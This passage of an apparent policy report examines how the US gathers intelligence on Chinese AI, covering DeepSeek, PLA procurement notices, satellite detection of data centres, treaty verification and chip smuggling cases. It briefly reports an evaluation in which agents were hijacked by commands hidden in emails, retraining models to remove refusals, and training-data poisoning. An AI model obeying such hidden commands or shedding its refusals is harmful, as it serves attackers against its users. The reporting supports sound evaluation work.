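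Chase also worries about intellectual property. He asked who would apply for a patent in a country whose government was known for stealing technology and giving it to other firms. Patents are a poor example because governments publish them, but the worry makes more sense for information that companies disclose in confidence. A foreign developer would hesitate to let American officials test an unreleased model if the same government passed foreign secrets to the developer's competitors.

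Briefing companies also puts the sources at risk. Suppose that a dozen people in Hangzhou know that a training run failed, and the CIA tells five American companies about it. A Chinese officer who learns what was in the briefing will start looking for the leak among those dozen people. Chinese intelligence also targets the companies themselves, and Google's handling of Linwei Ding gives little reason to be confident that they would keep the secret.

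A broad account of Chinese strategy is easy to defend. But if the briefings change what a company builds next, the CIA is doing what the rule was written to prevent, however its lawyers interpret the wording. The administration could argue openly, as Cohen does, that the rule should be dropped.

### What the agencies publish

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets out the intelligence agencies' joint view of the world for Congress and the public in its Annual Threat Assessment. The March edition (ODNI, 2026) devotes about a page to AI. ODNI writes that China aims to displace the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030 and is spreading AI "at scale" at home and abroad, helped by a large pool of talent, extensive data, government money and foreign partnerships. It also notes that the most advanced AI depends on advanced chips, which only a few regions can make.

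All of this could have been learned from public sources. China's cabinet, for example, announced the 2030 goal in a plan published in 2017. The AI section names no Chinese developer or model and doesn't estimate how far behind the Chinese companies are or how many chips they have. In 2025 the agencies judged that the PLA probably planned to use language models to create fake news and imitate people online, as reported in Dawn's *China poses top military cyber threat to US*, but the 2026 AI section makes no such prediction.

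The 2025 edition said China "almost certainly" had a strategy to become the most influential AI power, while the 2026 edition states the aim without that qualifier. The public text does not give the evidence behind the judgement, so readers cannot tell whether the agencies became more confident or only the wording changed. A critic in The National Interest (2026) liked much of the document but complained that it hedged on the most pressing matters, including specific current cyber operations.

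The classified version may contain far more. An agency that published its estimate of a Chinese company's chip stock would help the company work out how the agency knew. The public version is therefore a poor guide to what the agencies know, though a somewhat better one to what they want Congress and the public to worry about.

### Did DeepSeek take the agencies by surprise?

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, released a model called R1 that anyone could download. It worked through problems at length before answering, as OpenAI's o1 had done since September. It did about as well as o1 on mathematics and programming tests. A week later the American chip designer Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry.

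DeepSeek had hidden very little of this. In February 2024 it published a cheap way to train a model on mathematics. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and a program scores each of them. Every answer then gets an "advantage":

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

where rᵢ is the score of answer i, and the mean and standard deviation (sd) are those of the whole group. Suppose that 4 of 16 answers are right and score 1, while the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write the first kind and less likely to write the second. Earlier methods used another large model to judge how good each answer was, and the group average made that model unnecessary. DeepSeek later trained R1 this way.

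In May 2024 DeepSeek described a design that cut one of the main uses of memory in running a model by about 93 per cent compared with its previous model. In November it put a preview of R1 on its website, and ChinaTalk, an American newsletter, translated a long interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. On 26 December the company released V3, the model from which it built R1, along with a technical report. Someone who had followed these developments could have expected a Chinese rival to o1 within weeks.

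No agency has published what it told the White House that December, so it is unknown whether the agencies expected R1. Defense One's comparison shows that the public threat assessment of early 2024 discussed AI mainly in terms of new weapons, surveillance and fake content, but the assessment came out almost a year before R1 and proves little. Analysts may have missed the papers, or they may have written accurate reports that nobody senior read. R1 certainly surprised investors and many politicians, but nobody can judge whether it was an intelligence failure without seeing the classified reports.

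The open papers left gaps that spying could have helped fill. DeepSeek published the cost of V3's final training run, but not how many chips it owned or how many experiments had failed. It also did not disclose whether it had trained on American models' answers, as the agencies alleged in their September 2026 advisory. When a developer publishes its methods and weights, a spy can learn most about the chips, money and data that went into a model, and fairly little about what the model can do.

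### Testing a rival's released models

An agency that wants to know what a released Chinese model can do should run it on its own machines, where the developer cannot see the questions. Testers then set tasks with checkable results, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing code that exploits it, and repeat them many times. A model that refuses to plan a cyberattack may still be able to plan one, so testers can also retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, as a foreign army would.

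The file also gives a clue to the computing power behind it. A common rule of thumb for the arithmetic operations in a training run is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights per token, and the company reported 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Testers can count the weights themselves, but for the tokens they have to take the company's word. By DeepSeek's account the run took 2,048 chips a little under two months. A company with 50,000 chips could have produced the same file, so the estimate says almost nothing about what DeepSeek could train next.

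The US government has published few such tests. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had released only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months after the models came out, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS. CNAS wants assessments within 72 hours of a release, and a classified testing programme at the Energy Department. Testers can run a standard set of tasks in three days, but they can't find out what a model can do when used by people who have spent weeks learning to get the best from it, so the fast results would tend to understate the model's abilities.

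Such results can easily mislead, as a 2025 evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, shows. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were twelve times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. The test measured how easily an attacker could hijack an agent by hiding commands in material it reads, such as an email. The finding is a good reason for a company not to let DeepSeek handle its mail, but Chinese users face the same weakness, and it gives an analyst little idea of how dangerous China's AI is to anyone else.

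CNAS argues that officials should focus more on what Chinese models can do and less on how far they trail American ones. This is mostly right for cyberattacks, since a model that can break into a power company is dangerous even if American models are better. The gap still matters to defenders because a better model may let them find and fix vulnerabilities first.

Testing a developer's released models shows the minimum it can do. It cannot cover models that the company has finished but not yet released, or has decided to keep private. The public weights are also only the starting point for any military version. If the PLA retrains an open model on secret data and connects it to radar and drones, testing the original will not reveal those changes, and purchase notices or human sources become more useful.

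### China's record of American spying

Snowden's leak of NSA documents revealed the best documented American operation against a Chinese technology company. In March 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported from the documents that the agency had broken into servers at the Shenzhen headquarters of Huawei, the telecommunications manufacturer. The operation, called Shotgiant, gave the NSA access to the company's email archive and the secret source code of some products. Its aims included finding out whether Huawei worked for the PLA and learning how to exploit Huawei's equipment to spy on its foreign customers.

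The reports appeared two months after Obama issued his directive. The White House responded that it did not give intelligence to American companies to make them more competitive, and neither publication produced evidence that the NSA had passed the code to one of Huawei's rivals. The operation therefore fits the American rule, but this offered Huawei little reassurance, because the NSA still had its source code and Huawei had to trust the agency about where it went. Chinese companies have less reason to trust such assurances after the Post's report on the CIA briefings.

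Huawei also matters more to AI than it did then, because it designs chips that Chinese developers use instead of Nvidia's. Z.ai's GLM-5 model, for example, runs on them. The Snowden documents are too old to show whether the NSA still has access, though it would have a clear motive.

China's Ministry of State Security now makes its accusations in public. In September 2023 it wrote on its social media account that the NSA had been inside Huawei's servers since 2009, which largely repeated what the Snowden documents had shown. Its warnings about AI have been more general. In August 2025 it said that attackers could corrupt a model by slipping false material into its training data. That year the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travel to the United States, partly for fear that they would give away confidential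 information. Chinese courts try cases involving state secrets behind closed doors, so outsiders have no equivalent of the Ding trial to help them judge how much foreign spying there is.

The best recent confirmation came from Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, who told a Washington conference in September 2026 that the agency needed different intelligence targets to compete with China, MeriTalk reported. According to 凤凰网, he announced wider spying on Chinese companies, with a focus on AI, chips and biotechnology. China's commerce ministry responded that the Americans had exposed their own theft. In October it published draft rules to protect Chinese trade secrets from foreigners, and the science ministry proposed new export limits on 14 technologies, including some in AI.

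## Procurement notices, satellite images and power use: finding hidden programmes

An army has to tell companies what it wants to buy before they can bid for its contracts. The PLA publishes thousands of purchasing documents every year, and some describe work that Chinese officials rarely discuss in public. A secret project may never be put out to open tender, but it still needs chips, electricity and a building, which a foreign state can look for.

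Much of the public evidence on the PLA's AI purchases comes from two studies by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. They cover contracts the PLA awarded and requests it sent out in 2023 and 2024.

### Who sells AI to the PLA

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) analyses 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts awarded to 1,560 organisations. Most of what an army buys has nothing to do with AI, so the team searched procurement notices for a long list of Chinese keywords, such as "neural network" and "swarm", and put every match through two checks. A program searched the project's title for a second set of keywords, and an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, assessed whether the notice fitted CSET's definition of AI. A person decided only when the two checks disagreed.

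The definition covers anything outside medicine that "may involve" developing or using AI, including hardware and data collection. The title keywords include "data", "server" and "analysis". The total could therefore include orders for fairly ordinary servers, and it is better read as a count of purchases that might involve AI.

The team then examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts, after crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies. It called 243 of them "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not describe themselves as state-owned. These vendors won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the universities and research institutes. The state-owned companies won the most money, about $243 million compared with $101 million for the nontraditional vendors, because their average contract was more than four times as large.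 One state-owned company, the military electronics maker CETC, won 90 contracts, while the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92.

Vendors classed as "nontraditional" are not always independent. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute created Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker in this group, and two provincial-level governments invested heavily in it. iFlytek Digital, which won the most contracts in the group, with 20, used to belong to the speech recognition company iFlytek, whose executives still benefited from it after the sale. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many of these vendors almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state. Their finding that the PLA buys from many young companies still holds, since two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010.

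The team's evidence that state-owned companies face real rivals is weaker. All three kinds of organisation won just over 60 per cent of the contracts they bid for. But a notice names at most three bidders, and the comparison covers only organisations that had already won at least twice. It leaves out private companies that bid often and never won, so the rates could look alike even if private newcomers nearly always lost.

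The study also reports that the PLA published 1,249 AI-related award notices between May and December 2024, up from 1,039 in the same months of 2023. It gives the increase as 16 per cent, but these counts make it 20 per cent. It does not compare January to April because the notices for those months of 2023 are missing.

The 2,090 notices that state a price add up to $535.5 million over two years. That is less than a tenth of one per cent of China's military spending over the same period, assuming it spends $300 billion a year, which is at the low end of outside estimates. Most of the PLA's spending on AI probably goes through classified contracts or is included in the budgets of larger weapons programmes, though the PLA could also be spending very little.

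### What the PLA asks for

Requests for proposals contain more detail than award notices because a bidder needs to know what to build. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, collected more than 9,000 of them and sorted them in much the same way. GPT-4.1-mini translated the documents, and the researchers read a large subset and checked the translations against the Chinese originals. They focused on command, intelligence, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting, and left most requests for robots, chips and satellites to later studies.

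One PLA request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to find American ships and submarines, recognise people by their walk, make and detect deepfakes, or predict unrest from news and social media. A request for a tool to test encryption apparently referred to MISTY1, a cipher that Japan's government used until 2013. Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA may want to read messages that it intercepted years ago and could not decode.

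The PLA is this specific because it wants offers from companies that have never worked for it. None of the requests is for a major weapons system, and many have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which looks like experimentation.

Later requests show how quickly the PLA took up commercial language models. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a March 2025 notice in which a military unit in Anhui province sought a cyber training range that worked with DeepSeek's models and could carry out "intelligent attack". That May, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to run DeepSeek and Qwen models for studying electromagnetic and infrared signatures. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counts dozens of documents in six months that called for tools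 built on DeepSeek. McFaul and Bresnick use such notices to argue for tighter chip controls, but concede that the documents cannot show how widely the PLA uses American chips.

The most serious gap in both CSET studies is that they contain no classified tenders. Collecting more public documents would not fill this gap, because the PLA presumably keeps the most sensitive work for closed channels. McFaul and colleagues note that a company that does well on a public contract can gain access to contracts the PLA awards by invitation. A successful experiment could therefore disappear from the public record just as it becomes important.

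A request also shows only what someone in the PLA wanted. Probasco and colleagues do not know whether any supplier delivered a working system, and they could not be sure that some of the cyber requests involved AI. Many requests were too vague to classify, so they did not count them by type. Their statement that the PLA keeps returning to naval surveillance therefore rests on their reading of the requests. Outsiders cannot easily check it, because the originals are no longer online and the report omits references to individual documents, though the researchers invite readers to ask for them.

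### China closes its records

In 2022 and 2023, China began cutting off foreign access to several sources used in such research, including CNKI (the country's main database of academic papers), the company register Qichacha and parts of the financial service Wind. investingLive's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting also lists patents and procurement documents. According to BNN Bloomberg, China's internet regulator told data providers in March 2023 to restrict overseas access to sensitive information.

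Studies by American think tanks alarmed Beijing and were partly the cause of the loss of access, the Journal reported. One was an earlier CSET report on the PLA's access to American AI chips, for which researchers went through thousands of purchasing records (Taipei Times, 2023). CSET called the loss of access "dismaying" and said it would carry on.

Chinese officials had worried about this kind of research for years. *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026) cites a 2018 article on the website of China's state secrets administration, which argued that big data blurs the line between confidential and ordinary information. In 2022 China's cabinet told agencies to prevent leaks caused by "data aggregation". The worry is reasonable from the PLA's point of view, because 9,000 requests together give a fair idea of what the army thinks it lacks, even if a single request for image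 recognition software reveals little.

Fewer Chinese government websites block foreign visitors than it appears from abroad. Brussee tried to open all 13,508 official sites through connections in 14 countries. More than half would not load, but only about a tenth of all the sites were clearly blocking foreigners. The other failures mostly came from slow and fragmented networks, so a researcher who gets an error page cannot assume that information is being deliberately hidden.

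The PLA also polices the companies that handle its tenders. It disqualified one for sending information by email and WeChat and storing confidential documents on unprotected computers, according to Wang in *China’s military disqualifies procurement company for ‘serious risks’ of leaked secrets*.

Limits on access to Chinese data make procurement studies harder to check. Since April 2023 Qichacha has asked users for a Chinese phone number. This made it hard to verify earlier American government reports that relied on Qichacha, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023). CSET needed company registration data to study who owns the PLA's suppliers. Some of the knowledge is moving to commercial brokers such as Datenna, which sells mainly to the US government, according to Axios' *China data brokers find opportunity amid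 growing restrictions* (2023). As a result, American officials may stay well informed while the public learns less.

Incomplete publication distorts trends most. Suppose the PLA makes 1,000 AI purchases one year and publishes 60 per cent of them, then makes 1,200 the next year and publishes half. A researcher would count 600 notices in both years and report no growth. Conversely, the 20 per cent rise in CSET's award notices could overstate growth in purchases if the PLA published a larger share of them.

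CNAS's *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) warned that a lack of information makes miscalculation more likely. CNAS's own research had reportedly helped provoke the restrictions, so it had a stake in the matter. But the argument is good, because an analyst who can see that the PLA is still running three-month experiments has less reason to assume that it already has a finished weapon.

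Some useful records still become public. In November 2026, Baptista's *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reported on 26 procurement and company records from that year. One showed that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research, had bought two of Nvidia's H200 chips in October for about $123,000. The records contained little information about where the chips came from. Beijing is evidently willing to let foreigners read tenders that support its claims. A week later, *Can China’s chips power its AI boom?* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, cited an open tender as evidence that domestic technology could support the country's AI. In it, the operator China Telecom sought about 5,248 AI servers, far more than anything in the PLA notices.

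### What 100,000 chips look like from above

Procurement records can reveal a purchase as small as two chips. Satellites are useful for finding very large projects, which need so much power that their owners cannot easily hide the equipment.

An Nvidia H100 draws about 700 watts. The rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double this, to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. A site with 100,000 such chips therefore draws

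100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140,000 kW = 140 MW

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives nearly the same figures, 70 megawatts for the chips alone and about 150 with the other equipment. Drawing 140 megawatts for a year uses 1.2 terawatt-hours, about as much electricity as 115,000 American homes use.

For comparison, Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, which would draw about 23 megawatts by the same calculation. Musk's xAI opened a site with 100,000 H100s in Memphis in 2024, and developers have since built much larger ones. A secret project of this size would no longer be among the biggest in the world, but its operators would still have to hide a very large building.

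The power has to come through high-voltage lines and a substation, or from generators on the site. Nearly all of it turns into heat, which the site has to remove. Removing 140 megawatts of heat only by evaporating water would take about 5,000 tonnes of water a day, enough to fill two Olympic swimming pools. Many sites instead use fans and closed pipes, which need long rows of coolers on the roof or beside the building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says this cooling equipment is the main feature that sets data centres apart from other buildings. It concludes that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 7,000 to 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. The imagined site's power use is fourteen times that threshold.

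Analysts have the best chance of detecting a site during construction, when pipes, transformers and coolers are visible. A state could put the chips underground, but it would still have to dig a large hole and let the heat out. It could also use an existing industrial site, where heavy power lines and hot exhaust would not stand out. The Memphis site, for example, used to be an Electrolux factory.

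The sea is a less practical hiding place. Teague and colleagues conclude that infrared satellites would probably miss a working underwater data centre unless the water was shallow and calm. The builders would be easier to spot, because submarine-style hulls come from a few known shipyards and only 20 to 30 ships in the world may be suitable for laying the power cable. Microsoft's test capsule off Orkney used 240 kilowatts, so a 140-megawatt project would need nearly 600 such capsules.

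Repairs would be a bigger problem. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If failures grow in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour, often because of a fault that a technician would normally fix by hand. Teague and colleagues therefore think an underground or disguised site on land is more likely.

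Chip sales can also help reveal hidden programmes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. A secret project with 100,000 chips would need less than a tenth of those. Epoch had located the buildings for only 15 per cent of all the chips, but it used public sources and looked only for large sites, so an intelligence agency should do better.

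What people publish and whom they visit can also point to a hidden programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. An analyst could check whether Chinese AI researchers have similarly stopped publishing, though the restrictions on CNKI make this harder. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), two committees of the US House of Representatives found that people linked to a PLA cyber intelligence unit had repeatedly visited the Beijing headquarters of Z.ai, most recently in August. The visits suggest a working relationship, but the visitors could have been buying software, sharing secrets or giving orders.

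### What the verification papers rate as feasible

The most careful work on finding hidden AI projects comes from researchers who want treaties to limit AI and so need to know whether a state could cheat. They borrow from nuclear arms control the idea of national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that American and Soviet (later Russian) treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 let each side use these means to watch the other and forbade interference with them.

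Satellites did well at this because the treaties limited things a camera could count, such as missile silos. They play a smaller part in the AI proposals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six separate ways to check what a state does with thousands of chips over several months, and treats satellite images only as a supplement. Three of the six depend on people: national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. The other three use security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use.

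In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, because very few companies can make advanced chips. Inspectors could begin by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed.

| Method | Needs the watched state's consent | How ready it is |
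|---|---|---|
| Human sources, interception, hacking | No | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| Satellite images | No | Usable now, reliable above about 10 MW |
| Whistleblower programmes | No, though consent helps | Usable now, if someone is willing to talk |
| Staff interviews | Yes | Usable now, if inspectors can spot a lie |
| Inspectors who count chips | Yes | Usable now |
| Chips that report their own location | Yes | Needs chips that resist tampering |
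| Sensors and taps inside data centres | Yes | Needs years of research |

An intelligence agency spying on a rival can use only the methods that work without consent, and these give the least certain answers. Even with a treaty, finding hidden chips is the hardest part. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the job into watching known sites, keeping track of newly made chips, and finding chips that a state has already hidden. They argue that the first two remain technically possible however small the sites become, because inspectors can follow each chip from the factory. Searching for hidden chips gets harder as the sites shrink, because more ordinary buildings could hold them. They leave politics out, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States letting inspectors follow every chip today.

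In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) think rivals can probably see each other's frontier projects fairly well for now, because training needs many thousands of chips, but they warn that this could change. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI development. Hidden projects would complicate that plan, so their doubts about detection carry some extra weight.

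### Scattered sites, small experiments and shared buildings

A developer could spread 100,000 chips over 20 sites of 5,000 chips each. Each site would draw 7 megawatts, too little for satellites to detect reliably. In one simple method, every site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites periodically average their copies. If the model had a trillion weights of two bytes each, a copy would take up 2 terabytes and take 160 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit connection. The chips would spend most of their time waiting if the sites exchanged copies after every ten-second training step, but only about 4 per cent of it if they did so once an hour. Hourly exchanges would make training somewhat less efficient, because the copies would diverge in between.

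Spreading chips across many small sites helps hide a project from satellites, so Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors might have to watch quite small data centres. But 20 sites need more deliveries, more network lines and more people who know about the project, which probably makes it easier for a human source to find.

Research is even harder to detect. Scher cites an analysis which found that developers had worked out about half of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight of these chips draw about 11 kilowatts, as much as a home charger for an electric car. Scher calls such a cluster "effectively undetectable". Some ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a state that wanted to build a frontier model would eventually have to test its ideas on more chips. Satellite images might reveal the project only then,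 after much of the research was done.

Many military projects will never need a frontier training run. An army can take a finished commercial model, adapt it with secret data and run it in a commercial data centre among thousands of other customers. In January 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school openly signed two seven-month contracts, each worth about $62,000, for access to servers with eight H200 chips, so that it could adapt and train models. Baptista found little in the records about where the servers were. Even if an agency had known the building, eight chips would have used only a few hundredths of one per cent of the power at a 50-megawatt site.

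Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its computers are doing. A photograph of a missile silo is good evidence of a missile, but a photograph of a data centre can't show whether it runs an online shop or a system that picks targets. A civilian laboratory could similarly serve as cover for the Soviet Union's biological weapons work. Power readings might help to distinguish a large training run from the uneven demand of ordinary customers, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that they would work against a state trying to disguise its activity. If the PLA rents space in a data centre that Alibaba built for its customers, images will show only Alibaba's building, and an American agency would need an informant or access to the network to find out that the PLA was there.

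## Smuggling cases and licence records: intelligence and export controls

A government can try to control which chips go into a Chinese data centre even if it cannot see what the data centre is running. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Intelligence helps officials enforce these controls, which also produce records such as licence applications, blacklists and criminal charges.

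### Which chips need a licence

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls chips mainly by a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The control list includes every data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more, and some that score less. The rules also cover chips made for Nvidia in Taiwan, because those chips depend on American technology.

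For more than three years the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would refuse any application to send such chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended that presumption for some of them in January. BIS now decides case by case on chips that score below 21,000, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The chips must also have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as roughly the level of the H200. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, so it does not qualify.

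The rule, published in the Federal Register, caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half of what American customers receive. The buyer must also keep unauthorised companies from using the chips remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that an independent tester must check the product in the United States before it is shipped. The chips incur a 25 per cent tariff as they pass through the country. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* connects the tariff to Donald Trump's promise to allow the sales in return for a quarter of the revenue.

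A Chinese company could also rent chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tries to stop this. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, which works out at

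12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H200s

These would draw about one megawatt with their cooling, a tenth of the minimum that satellites can reliably detect. BIS will therefore need customer records or informants to find most violations. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, so a Chinese company could presumably still rent 700 chips at each of a few unconnected sites.

| Transaction | Rule since November 2026 |
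|---|---|
| H200-class chip from the US to China | Licence, decided case by case |
| More powerful chip to China | Licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse |
| Listed chip for a Chinese-owned company in another country | Licence |
| Listed chip to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand | Licence, unless the buyer is American and qualifies for an exemption |
| Listed chip for a data centre that rents more than the threshold to Chinese companies | Licence |

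Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release on the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than BIS, directed and wrote the rule.

Sharing knowledge can require a licence too. If an American company shows controlled plans for a chipmaking machine to a Chinese engineer in its California office, or explains them aloud, the law treats this as an export to China. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The rule does not cover permanent US residents or published information.

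The Biden administration tried to add the weights of some AI models to the control list in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it removed the entry in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. The list covers the chips used to train frontier models but no longer has an entry for the weights, which are far easier to copy.

### How Megaspeed came to be on the blacklist

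The Entity List names companies that need a licence even for goods others can buy freely. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decide who goes on it. They can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Intelligence matters because military buyers rarely identify themselves as such, and these departments can draw on intercepts and agents' reports as well as trade records.

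In a joint statement with Commerce, the Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought Nvidia chips, in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring chip sales. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed to check how it was using the chips and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

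BIS moved to list Megaspeed and six other companies on 23 November 2026, seventeen months after the visit. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS does not claim in the rule that any diversion took place. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

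Some of the most serious claims about Megaspeed come from intelligence that the public cannot examine. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) collects the press reports. In one, the New York Times cited unnamed people who described a highly classified memo warning that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was close to "a Chinese spy". A House committee identified the alleged spy in its letters as a Megaspeed executive. Nobody has released the memo, and prosecutors have announced no charges.

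Singapore asked the Americans for help in September 2025 and later complained of "limited information or assistance". The Americans may have been protecting a criminal case or a source, but only Singapore's police can search a building in Singapore. Washington's handling of the case has also drawn suspicion. Nvidia's general counsel reportedly contacted the investigators in August 2025, citing permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the official who oversees BIS. The investigators declined to meet, and Kessler told them to proceed "strictly by the book". AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026) reports that House Democrats have since asked Commerce what influence Nvidia had. Commerce maintains that it followed the rules. Without the files, outsiders cannot tell whether the long delay protected an investigation or a large exporter.

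Listing companies one at a time is slow compared with registering a new one, which a smuggler can do in days. In September 2025 BIS began automatically applying the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. After a trade truce with China, it suspended that rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025).

### The prosecutions, and how much gets through

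Under the second Trump administration, prosecutors had charged seventeen people in six chip-smuggling investigations by mid-November 2026, according to the Department of Justice.

The largest known case involves servers worth about $2.5 billion. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two other people with conspiring from around October 2023 to send Nvidia-equipped servers to China without licences. One of the others, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Liaw denies the charges. If each chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, $2.5 billion would buy about 62,500 chips.

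In Texas, Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Over about eight months, they had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, using false paperwork about the contents and destination of the shipments. In a much smaller Florida case announced the next month, prosecutors accused four people of sending 400 older Nvidia A100 chips to China through Janford Realtor, a company that had never sold any property. They alleged that the group received about $3.9 million from China and that agents stopped two further shipments.

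Another Californian case had only reached the arrest stage by October 2026. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reported that the defendant owned a technology company. *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) reported that the servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork.

These cases show how chips are smuggled but not how many. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for CNAS in 2025, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, has since estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If that figure includes power for cooling and other equipment, it would equal just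 over a million H100s, or fewer of the newer chips, which draw more power.

The SemiAnalysis figure has no published margin of error. It does not contradict the earlier figure, which covers a single year. If the SemiAnalysis figure is roughly right, even the Super Micro case would account for only about one in seventeen diverted chips.

Many deals also begin legally. CBS News found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or resold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). A sale within the United States normally needs no export licence, so BIS may have no licence application for the original purchase.

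### Evidence that the public or the accused cannot see

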